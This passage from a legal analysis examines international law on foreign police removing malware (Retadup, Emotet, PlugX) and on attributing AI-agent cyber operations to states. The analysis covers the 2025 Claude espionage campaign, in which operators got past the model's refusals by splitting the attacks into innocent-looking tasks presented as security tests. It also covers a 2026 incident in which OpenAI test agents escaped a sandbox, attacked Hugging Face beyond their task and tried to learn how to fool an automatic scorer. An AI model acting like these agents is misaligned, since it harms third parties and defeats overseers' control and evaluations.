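By late August the gendarmes had neutralised 850,000 infections, most of them in Latin America. *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* (Kenny, 2021) reports that the machines were in 140 states. Later French counts are about 1.3 million, probably because more machines had contacted the server by then.

Accounts differ on what the police command did. Avast says that it made the worm destroy itself. In Futura's *FIC 2020 : la cybergendarmerie fait l'autopsie de l'anéantissement d'un réseau de botnets* (2020), the gendarme who led the team says that they offered the worm an update file with nothing in it, and that the worm stayed on the computers as an empty shell. He insisted that "we did not disinfect the computers", because prosecutors had warned that using a script to neutralise the network would be illegal under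 French law. Whether the file was empty matters less under international law, because the gendarmes deliberately used it to change how foreign machines behaved.

Apart from the FBI's help, the accounts mention no request to another government. Kenny concludes that France apparently acted without the consent of the states where the machines were. Marc Watin-Augouard, a retired general who ran the gendarmerie's research centre, came close to confirming this in a 2019 article for InCyber. He wrote that if France had tried to cooperate with every state concerned, the botnet would still be active. He added that France had harmed none of those states and that none had complained. Kenny, writing eighteen months later, mentions no objection either.

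The general's main legal argument is that the police never reached into anyone's computer, because the infected machines always contacted the server first and so in effect requested the removal of the malware. This describes the traffic correctly, but the same argument would mean that criminals who run botnets don't intrude either, since they also wait for infected machines to call in before sending orders. Shortly after the gendarmes announced the operation, France published its strict position on sovereignty, and Kenny points out that under that position France had just violated the sovereignty of a great many states.

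The result is probably the same under the Tallinn Manual's narrower test. The operation caused no damage, so there was no violation on territorial grounds. But the Manual's other ground does not require damage, and the gendarmes had done police work that belonged to the local government. Of the positions described earlier, only the British one clearly permits what France did.

Two years later, in January 2021, police from eight countries did something similar to Emotet, a program that criminals used to deliver other malware. They placed an update on servers they had seized. Infected computers fetched it, which cut them off from the criminals, and a timer in the update removed Emotet on 25 April. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly one million. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, played a large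 part, putting its own cleaning software on infected machines. Many experts thought this at least strained the law, according to heise's *Botnet Plug-X*. A US affidavit specified that foreign police, not FBI agents, had replaced the file on a server overseas, as BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* notes.

### PlugX and the choice left to each state

PlugX lets hackers control other people's computers remotely. A variant from 2020 also copies itself onto USB drives, and it spread around the world. The US government says China paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop this variant. The malware contains the IP address of its command server, and infected computers kept contacting that address after the operators stopped using it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7.

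*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the two Sekoia researchers' server each day. Over six months the total passed 2.5 million, from more than 170 countries. The researchers found two ways to clean the infected computers. The simpler was to send a command, already built into PlugX, that tells the malware to delete itself. The same short reply from the server worked on every infected computer, but it did not clean infected USB drives. The alternative was to send a program that would clean both the computer and any drive plugged into it. The researchers called this very intrusive, because it would rearrange the folders on the drive and remove files that PlugX had collected there.

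Sekoia could therefore have sent the deletion command to every infected machine that called in. But a private company that changes strangers' computers without permission risks prosecution, and Sekoia left the decision to national police forces and computer emergency teams. It called the idea "sovereign disinfection".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* explains how a government could use this offer. Sekoia took a week to build a website where a participating country logged in, viewed statistics on its infected machines, and selected the networks or address ranges to clean. When an infected computer next contacted the server, the server checked the computer's address against the selection and, if it matched, sent the cleaning command and logged it. A government could therefore permit cleaning on only one internet provider's network, perhaps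 to keep untested commands away from its hospitals.

The Paris prosecutor's office and the gendarmerie supervised the operation, which began on 18 July 2024. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in cleaning, and ten went ahead. By late December the server had sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 IP addresses. Each address received nearly eleven commands on average, plausibly because many computers can share one address and an infected USB drive can reinfect a clean machine.

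### The American warrants

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The ninth application, the department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, describes the procedure. The FBI would work with the French police, who held the server used to send commands to the malware. It would use the malware to get each infected machine's address, identify the machines in the United States, and send the deletion command only to those. The FBI had tested the command and found that it affected no legitimate files. An attachment listed the five permitted steps, from deleting the malware's files to removing the temporary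 script that deleted them. The warrant did not allow the FBI to make any other change or copy the owners' files.

The warrant covered only "U.S.-based computers", mainly because of the American rule on search warrants. The rule lets a judge authorise remote searches outside the judge's own district if criminals have damaged computers in at least five federal districts, but a computer in Nigeria is not in any federal district. The criminal statute behind the warrant also protects some computers outside the United States, if their use affects American commerce or communications. An American prosecutor may therefore be able to charge a hacker for infecting a computer in Nigeria, even though the FBI has no American warrant to remove the malware. This is the ordinary difference between a state's power to make law and its power to enforce it.

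France also needed permission, because its police helped to change computers in the United States. The FBI's participation supplied American consent, and the warrant made the change lawful under American law. Both were necessary, because a government may consent to an act by foreign police that its own law forbids, and a local judge's order can't authorise anything in a third country.

The FBI removed the malware without the owners' consent. It asked the court to delay notice until January 2025 so that the hackers could not alter the malware in response, and then notified owners through their internet providers. Under international law, the relevant consent is the state's. The warrant and the notice protected the owners under domestic law.

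### Who can consent, and to what

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that consents to an act has no claim over it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the state must actually have expressed its consent, which cannot be presumed on the ground that the state would have agreed if asked. This defeats one of Watin-Augouard's arguments for Retadup, that the states concerned "might even thank France" for its help, because France still had to obtain their consent. Consent must also come before the act or during it. If a state approves only afterwards, it may lose its claim, but the act was still wrongful when it happened.

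Which official can consent on a state's behalf depends on what the consent is for. According to the commentary, consent to a foreign military base would normally require a much more senior official than consent to a search of embassy premises. For malware removal, a police force or national cybersecurity agency may well be senior enough, provided that its own law gives it the power. That condition can be an obstacle, as in Germany, where the BKA told heise that it could not use the French method, mainly because the federal police lack emergency powers against cybercrime. Heise was sceptical, since the BKA had taken more intrusive action against Emotet. If a BKA official had nevertheless logged in and selected German networks, France could probably have relied on the official's apparent authority, unless it knew or should have known that the BKA lacked the power.

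Germany's cybersecurity agency instead reported infections to internet providers, which were supposed to tell their customers. The agency has found that such reports lead to very few clean-ups, but it also said Germany had very few PlugX infections left by January 2025.

Sekoia's server sent the command only to networks that the consenting state had chosen through the portal, and the state could examine the command in advance. But the server filtered by internet address, which shows a computer's physical location only roughly, as the FBI's affidavit acknowledges. Many companies route traffic from foreign branches through one office, so a command that Austria had approved for an Austrian address might run on a machine in a neighbouring country that had not consented. NotPetya reached other countries through the same kind of company network.

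### Reading foreign data and changing it

Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state needs a permissive rule from custom or a treaty to act on another state's territory without consent. The obvious candidate is the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, which 64 states had ratified by 2019.

Article 32 lets police access data stored in another country without that state's authorisation in two cases. They may read data that is open to the public, wherever it is stored. They may also use a computer in their own country to access or receive data stored in another member state, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees voluntarily. For example, a Spanish suspect might open a mailbox stored in Portugal and show it to the Spanish police.

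Cleaning an infected computer doesn't fit either provision. Most owners of the Retadup machines didn't know about the worm, so they could hardly have agreed to its removal. Even their consent would not have been enough, because Article 32 covers only accessing or receiving data. The drafters had considered deletion, since Article 19 requires each member to give its police the power to remove data from a computer they have searched, but only on the member's own territory. Treating deletion differently from access makes sense, because when a person chooses to show data to foreign police, the computer works as before, whereas police who delete a program decide what runs on a machine in another country, and that country has to deal with any mistake.

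Article 32 doesn't forbid deletion either. According to the convention's official explanatory report, the drafters listed only the situations on which everyone agreed, and other situations are "neither authorised, nor precluded". The prohibition comes from the general rule against enforcement abroad, to which Article 32 is a narrow exception. A state that wants to disable an attacker's server, as Japan's law allows, therefore needs another justification.

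### The cost of asking

The best argument for the Retadup approach is that it cleaned far more machines. The French police neutralised 850,000 infections in under two months without asking for consent. With PlugX, they asked first and reached 5,539 addresses in five months, about 6 per cent of the number that had been contacting the server on an ordinary day. Addresses only roughly indicate the number of machines, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Computers left infected also endanger others. Aimé and Meslay, who took over a dead botnet for $7, warn that someone else can revive one.

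*Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) provides some support for this argument. Wilde and Landi interviewed dozens of current and former officials and outside specialists, and found that cooperation between police forces is cumbersome even among allies and usually impossible among adversaries. Extradition can take months or years, and police can't count on a host state consenting to a takedown. Wilde and Landi want like-minded democracies to agree on standard criteria that make consent simpler, and don't conclude that police should stop asking for it.

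The number of computers cleaned of PlugX stayed low mainly because the worst-affected countries did not take part. Delay seems to have mattered less. Sekoia made its offer public in April 2024 and the first cleaning began in July, which is a tolerable wait for a worm that had been spreading since 2020. Around 15 countries had more than 80 per cent of the infections, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, and Candid.Technology lists Nigeria, India, China and Iran as the most affected. In an updated report of December 2024, quoted in The Hacker News (2024), Sekoia said that the countries requesting disinfection were not the most infected ones, and that some had approved only certain networks. A faster procedure would not have helped much with governments that never asked for cleaning. Iran and China seem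 unlikely to invite French police to change computers on their territory, and sovereignty entitles them to refuse.

The need for secrecy is a better excuse than the need for speed for removing Retadup without first asking other states. PlugX's operators had abandoned the address, so Sekoia could advertise its offer at a conference. Retadup's authors were still active, and a request to 140 governments would probably have leaked. But secrecy excuses only what happened before the takeover. Once the gendarmes had the server and the FBI had taken down the rest, the authors could no longer send anyone ransomware. Avast's analysis shows that when the original server had no new orders for a machine, it sent the worm a command to sleep. The gendarmes could perhaps have kept sending that command while France asked the dozen or so worst-affected states for permission. The worm would have kept copying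 itself to USB drives in the meantime, which is a real harm, but the mining had largely stopped. A sleep command is also an order to a foreign machine, though a much smaller intrusion than permanently disabling a program.

### Whether silence about Retadup is acceptance

If 140 states let a foreign police force change computers on their territory and none complained, perhaps they accept that police may do such things. Wilde and Landi describe how, as cross-border operations become routine, silence could count as acceptance, which could eventually become customary law.

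In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission said that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Retadup meets these conditions poorly. Governments could read about the operation in the press, but France did not warn the owners of the infected machines, and Watin-Augouard says that tracing them would have been exceptionally long and complex. So a government in Latin America may not have known which of its computers the gendarmes had changed. It also had little reason to protest against free help in fighting a crime, and doing so would have been embarrassing. States that object to foreign policing in principle may have decided that this was a bad case to contest, or they may have complained in private.

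A practice supports a new rule only if states follow it because they think the law allows it. But shortly after announcing the Retadup operation, France published a legal position under which it was unlawful, and in 2024 French prosecutors supervised a clean-up that went ahead in each state only at that state's request. Watin-Augouard, who defends the Retadup operation, doesn't claim a general right to clean foreign computers either. He relies on good faith, on the fact that the infected computers initiated the contact, and even on self-defence, which is far-fetched against a worm that mined cryptocurrency.

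Kenny instead argues that Retadup, Emotet and a French police operation against the encrypted phone network EncroChat show that the French position is stricter than what states with cyber capabilities actually do, and that states should agree on a minimum effect below which there is no violation. Germany moved in that direction in March 2021, between the Emotet update and the removal date, when it said that negligible effects below a certain threshold do not by themselves violate territorial sovereignty. Such a threshold would excuse many harmless intrusions, but not necessarily police work, where the objection is that a foreign government has done the local government's job. The states' silence about Retadup suggests that they won't pursue a claim over a harmless clean-up, but it is poor evidence that they have given up the right to do so.

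### From one tested command to an agent's choices

Consent was fairly easy to define for PlugX because the police used the same deletion command on every machine. An official in Lisbon or Zagreb could read what it did, have an engineer test it, and approve exactly that, and the American judge could approve a list of five steps.

An AI agent would be useful because it could act differently on each computer. It might delete the malware on one, install a missing patch first on another, and leave the malware alone on a third because it is entangled with accounting software. It might also deal with the USB drives that the PlugX command left infected. But the agent would choose these actions after seeing each machine, so nobody could give the consenting state a complete list beforehand, and the state would have to consent to a purpose and some limits instead. Consent to "remove PlugX" leaves open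 whether the agent may restart a computer, change a password or close a network port. Restarting an office computer is a nuisance, but restarting one that displays readings from a water plant's pumps could leave the operators without those readings for several minutes.

Sekoia's rejected program shows the difficulty on a small scale. It contained no AI, but its effects depended on what it found, because it moved folders and removed files on any drive that was plugged in. Its makers called it very intrusive for this reason, and the campaign relied mainly on the plain deletion command.

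Testing is also a less reliable guide to what an agent will do than to what a fixed command will do. Once the FBI had tested its single command, it had a good idea of what would happen on thousands of similar machines. A test of an agent shows how it behaved on the test machines, but the next machine may have software that the testers never saw. To choose well, the agent must also inspect the computer, perhaps reading files and settings, whereas the American warrant forbade copying the owners' files. An agent's clean-up may therefore need permission to search, which a government could reasonably refuse even if it wanted the malware removed.

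A careful state could limit its consent to actions it has tested on networks it has chosen, and require the agent to ask before doing anything else. It could also demand a log of every command, like the one Sekoia's server kept. If the agent then cleaned a second infected machine across the border, or installed a patch the state had not approved, that act would fall outside the consent, and Article 20 would no longer protect the state whose police run the agent. On Schmitt's strict view of sovereignty, the agent's misreading of its instructions would not excuse the act.

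## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude: tracing an agent to a state

The French police announced what they had done to computers infected with Retadup, but a state that sends an agent to spy usually denies it. The victim then has to find out who ran the agent before it can hold anyone responsible. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed that someone was using Claude to break into organisations' networks. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and China rejected the accusation.

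### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the operators targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not name the targets, some of which may count as critical infrastructure in their own countries. But the operators were collecting information, and Anthropic reported no disruption of services.

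The operators built a framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. For each intrusion, a person entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own and described them as security tests by a legitimate company.

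Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators approved the important steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

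### The evidence against China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its conclusion about the group but gave no reasons in its November report. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, noted the omission.

Anthropic's staff later explained the attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The logs showed that people worked from about nine to six and were inactive at weekends and on one Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose. In December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to Congress that the technical evidence came from the network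 the operators used to hide their location, and that they also kept Chinese lunch breaks. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Office hours are weak evidence of Chinese state involvement. Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia share China's time zone, private contractors work office hours too, and anyone who wants to look Chinese can keep the same hours. The holiday slightly narrows the list of possible operators. Overlapping infrastructure is much better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it.

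Outsiders therefore had little to check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same intruder. A critical article, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that government advisories on Chinese espionage do include such traces, and that other organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research labs.

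Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, had a different doubt. She questioned why a Chinese state group that could use private models at home would choose an American one whose developer would probably notice. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but Graham's explanation is simpler, that the group used Claude because American models were the best available.

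Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know Anthropic's account of the campaign, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking (The Star). Yet a month earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had itself accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that supplies standard time to China's power, finance and transport systems (Fortune, 2025). The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its post.

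### Technical, political and legal attribution

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes political attribution from technical and legal attribution. Political attribution is a public declaration of blame, which may rest on intelligence or diplomatic calculation. Only legal attribution can support countermeasures.

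Anthropic's attribution was mostly technical. Political attribution followed at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in December, where Representative Seth Magaziner blamed China's government for the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States and cited the attack as a reason not to sell it advanced chips. He spoke as a legislator, so his statement was not a formal accusation by the United States.

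Neither Anthropic nor Magaziner established legal attribution. "State-sponsored", which is not a legal category, could describe officers of a ministry, a company following a ministry's orders, or a criminal group that a ministry pays but does not direct. The officers' conduct would be attributable to China, and the company's probably would be too, but payment alone would not make China responsible for the criminal group's conduct.

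### From an affected machine to a state

Tracing an agent to a state takes several steps, and different people hold the evidence for each:

| Link | What an investigator must show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine to attacking server | Which outside computers gave the machine commands | The affected organisation and its network provider |
| Server to AI account | Which account ran the agent behind those commands | The developer, or whoever hosts the model |
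| Account to customer | Which person or firm controlled the account | The developer, payment companies and network providers |
| Customer to group | That the customer worked with a particular set of hackers | Security companies and intelligence agencies |
| Group to state | That the group belonged to the state or acted on its orders | The acting state, and foreign agencies that spy on it |

The victim controls only the first link. Even the third link can be difficult to trace, because an account does not identify the person using it. The group in the Claude campaign used many accounts and reached them through a hidden network. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a peaceful example of the same problem. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts but only 17,000 people behind them.

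A developer's logs supply the second link and help with the next two. Investigators of ordinary hacking have to infer the operators' aims from malware and traces on the victims' machines. Anthropic had the operators' timestamped instructions, could see which steps people had approved and which Claude had taken alone, and knew whom to warn. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and that it could do so only because the group was using an American company's systems.

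A year later, Anthropic (2026) linked another Claude user to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group, based on the user's methods and targets, and the online name of a Russian-speaking operator. It described the evidence as consistent with Russian state espionage, which was more cautious than what it had said about China.

Logs show what the customer typed, but they would not show a ministry's order to the group's manager unless someone pasted it into a prompt. Someone also has to connect the logs with the intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, described later, identifying the agents as OpenAI's took time.

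When an agent runs on downloaded weights, the developer has no logs of its activity. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer sees no prompts and has no account to ban. The operator may keep records but can delete them.

Csernatoni and Pawlak mention an intermediate case. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that sent requests to an open model through Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The platform could at least have recorded those requests. If APT28 had copied the model to its own server, investigators would have had to rely on traces in Ukraine and on ordinary intelligence work.

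Graham warned Congress that if China's models caught up with American ones, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." He was arguing for limits on chip exports, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, but his point about logs is right. Logs will mostly identify operators who are careless or who need the best hosted model, and that may not include a careful intelligence service.

### The Monterrey water utility

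In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The security company Gambit later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems, examined more than 350 of them and reports in *AI in the Breach* that most were malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker had given Claude the broad task of gathering information across the utility's internal network. Claude identified a server that linked the office computers to the water system's operational technology and rated it an important target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then tried many likely passwords, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology.

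Dragos could identify the AI models involved; the attacker had also used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. But it could not identify the attacker, and found no overlap with any group it already tracked. The two developers' account records might help identify the attacker. On Dragos' evidence alone, Mexico has no basis for accusing any state, and a criminal attacker is at least as plausible as a state one.

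### Instructions, direction or control

If investigators identify the operator, legal attribution depends on the operator's relation to the state. Articles 4 and 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility cover the state's own organs, including officials who exceed their orders, if they act in an official capacity.

Private operators usually come under Article 8, which attributes their conduct to a state if they carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, and Chen and colleagues treat them as separate tests. A state gives instructions when it orders or requests particular conduct. The instructions need not be detailed, but the state isn't responsible if the private party goes beyond them. Direction is the least developed test and seems to mean a continuing relationship in which the state leads the private party. Lawyers argue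 mostly about control.

Much government support falls short of all three. A state may shelter hackers, encourage them, and give them money or tools without becoming responsible for their intrusions under Article 8. It can become responsible afterwards under Article 11 if it clearly adopts the conduct as its own, but approving of the conduct or profiting from it is not enough.

### Effective control and overall control

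The International Court of Justice set out the stricter test of control in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, organised and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose targets and plan operations. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred.

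The court applied the same test in the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* case, when it considered whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces. It required proof that Serbia had given instructions for each operation or had effective control over it, and found neither proved.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had adopted a broader test, called overall control, in *Tadić* (1999). Under this test, a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it supports the group, for example with money or training, and also helps to organise or plan the group's general activities, even if it does not direct each operation. The International Court of Justice rejected the test in 2007 because it would stretch state responsibility too far, though the court was more open to using it to decide whether an armed conflict is international.

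Chen and colleagues find that most courts and writers prefer effective control, as do the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland in their papers on cyberspace. Supporters of overall control reply that states can easily design cyber operations to stay just below the stricter threshold. Chen and colleagues think that overall control might one day become a special rule for cyberspace, but that it is too early to say it has. They add that overall control would not cover many loosely connected hackers, who lack the organisation that the *Tadić* test requires.

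### A contractor whose agent picks the targets

Suppose country A's intelligence ministry pays a private company to learn what it can about country B's economy. The company gives an AI agent that goal and lets it choose the targets. As in Monterrey, the agent finds a water utility's control systems and tries thousands of passwords. It fails to get in, but the attempts trigger a security feature that locks the utility's engineers out of their accounts for a day.

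The law treats the agent's choices as the company's conduct, not as the acts of a separate party, so B only has to connect the company with A.

B's best argument is probably that the company acted on A's instructions. The ministry asked about B's economy, which includes the water supply, and instructions can be general. The test in the International Law Commission's commentary is whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Locking out the engineers looks incidental, since it resulted from the attempt to get in. If the ministry had asked only about banks, the company would have exceeded its instructions at the water utility, and the argument would fail. If the ministry's own officers had run the agent, A would be responsible even if they had exceeded their instructions.

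Effective control is harder for B to prove. The ministry did not choose the utility and may have learned of the incident only afterwards. The result would be different if ministry officials had approved each intrusion, as the operators did in the Claude campaign, because they could then have stopped this one. The test therefore gives ministries a bad incentive to avoid supervising a contractor's agent closely, since close supervision would make them responsible for what the agent does.

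Under the overall control test, A would probably be responsible, since it pays the company and sets its general programme. This seems fairer, because a state that pays for an agent with an open-ended goal has accepted that the agent will choose targets nobody listed. But the company is not an armed group, and the International Court of Justice has rejected this test for deciding state responsibility, so B could not rely on it.

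B might also invoke Article 5, which covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Chen and colleagues accept that a contract can confer such authority, for example when a state hires private firms for national cyber defence. This would help B because A would be responsible even if the company exceeded its instructions. But B would have to show that the company was exercising public authority and not just selling information, and a contract for espionage is likely to be secret.

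### The proposal for three separate levels

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for attributing an autonomous operation at three levels. The technical level concerns which state's system acted, the operational level who deployed it, and the command level who commanded the deployment. The levels are independent, so a finding at one does not settle the others.

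Each level of attribution has its own test. Technical attribution requires several independent clues that point to the same state, such as reused code and shared servers. Operational attribution requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Command attribution requires that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use. The command test comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court.

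Malik and colleagues apply the tests to three operations. They rate the technical evidence for Stuxnet strong and consider the technical question resolved for NotPetya, but neither operation passes at the other two levels. Neither used AI. The third case is Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government blames on China. They call it the most AI-intensive of the three, although the technique they describe, using a network's own tools to avoid leaving traces, does not require AI. They rate the technical evidence weak and the command level impossible to resolve.

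Keeping the questions separate is sensible, because people can easily mistake evidence about a machine for evidence about a government. Malik and colleagues are also right that Article 8 is unnecessary when a state's own organ deploys the system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and adds that autonomy changes neither Article 4 nor Article 8.

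The individual tests are less convincing. The operational test demands more than the law does. Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, so a victim who can prove that Russian military intelligence released NotPetya does not have to produce the order to release it. American prosecutors charged six named officers, yet Malik and colleagues class the operation as undocumented at the operational level. The acting state normally holds the deployment record, so it could prevent the test from being met by keeping it secret.

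The command test concerns individual guilt, and the Rome Statute covers crimes such as genocide and war crimes, but not peacetime espionage. Even in war, the test may be hard to meet. As Malik and colleagues acknowledge, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in *Blaškić* that a commander's awareness of some risk, however low, is not enough, although the Rome Statute's wording is broader.

The Claude campaign also doesn't fit the framework's assumption that a state fields its own system, because this group rented one. An investigator asked which state's system acted would have to answer that it was an American company's model on American infrastructure. If the group was a contractor, Article 4 would not apply, and the investigator would have to return to Article 8, where the main difficulty lies. The framework would be more useful if it asked which account ran the agent, who gave the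 agent its goal and access, and what relation that person had to a state, and left the commander's guilt to criminal courts.

### How much proof a state needs

Neither of these papers gives a standard of proof, and international law has no single standard. The International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence for exceptionally grave charges such as genocide. Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing view outside court as a sliding scale, on which a state needs better evidence for a more severe response, so a diplomatic protest can rest on weaker evidence than a countermeasure.

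Governments describe only loosely how certain a state must be when it attributes an operation to another state. The Czech Republic asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty", and Estonia wants reasonable but not absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution doesn't justify a lower standard. Chen's Chinese and European teams disagree about whether the law sets any minimum outside court. The Chinese team thinks a state must reach some threshold before it takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence. The European team thinks the state acts at its own risk and may itself commit a wrongful act if it blames the wrong country.

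A state that accuses another normally has to produce the evidence. Some writers would instead require the state whose infrastructure an attack came from to prove that it was not responsible, because it has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in existing law. Such a rule would have had an odd result here, because the United States would have had to prove that it was not responsible for a campaign run through Anthropic's servers.

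States need not publish their evidence when they accuse another state. No government that has set out its legal position accepts a duty to do so, according to Chen and colleagues, although UN experts agreed in 2015 that accusations against states should be substantiated. Russia says that states should not blame one another publicly without technical evidence. Germany sees explaining an accusation as a way to make it more credible. The Chinese team worries that secrecy makes mistakes more likely and could lead to countermeasures against an innocent state, especially in a crisis, when governments have little time to check.

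By these standards, the evidence Anthropic has published could support a protest or a request that China investigate. It is too weak to justify countermeasures, because the link between the group and the Chinese state rests largely on infrastructure that outsiders cannot examine and on targets that would interest a Chinese ministry. A government that had seen the withheld material and had its own intelligence about the group might have a much stronger case.

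Anthropic's logs were on its own systems, so nobody had to break into a Chinese computer to read them. This gives developers' logs a legal advantage over other intelligence, because spies often enter foreign computers to connect hackers with a government, which may violate sovereignty. Chen's Chinese team thinks a state should not base a public accusation on evidence obtained by such intrusions. The European team would let the state use the evidence but hold it responsible for how it got it. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1949, when it condemned Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters but still relied on what the sweep had found. Even with Anthropic's logs, China could reasonably object that an American company selected the evidence and that no neutral expert had examined it.

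## The Hugging Face intrusion: responsibility for a private company's agents

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some of the agents escaped from the test. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the usual sense, although many developers depend on it. But the legal question of who is responsible when a private company accidentally lets its agents escape would be much the same if they had reached a power company.

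### The intrusion and its discovery

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the open internet, but some got out through a previously unknown flaw. On 11 July they began an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days.

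Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous system of agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who ran the agents or which model they used. According to Fortune (2026), the agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed.

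In a post on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own, named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype as the models involved, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. This matters to other governments too, because a state will seldom hear of an escape before the company does.

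OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

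Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to get the answers to the test, as OpenAI first thought. Many had tasks that were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. They had already worked out the answers the scorer expected, but wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway. This account of the motive draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but it is not certain, because there was far too much material to read and the researchers relied heavily on AI to analyse it.

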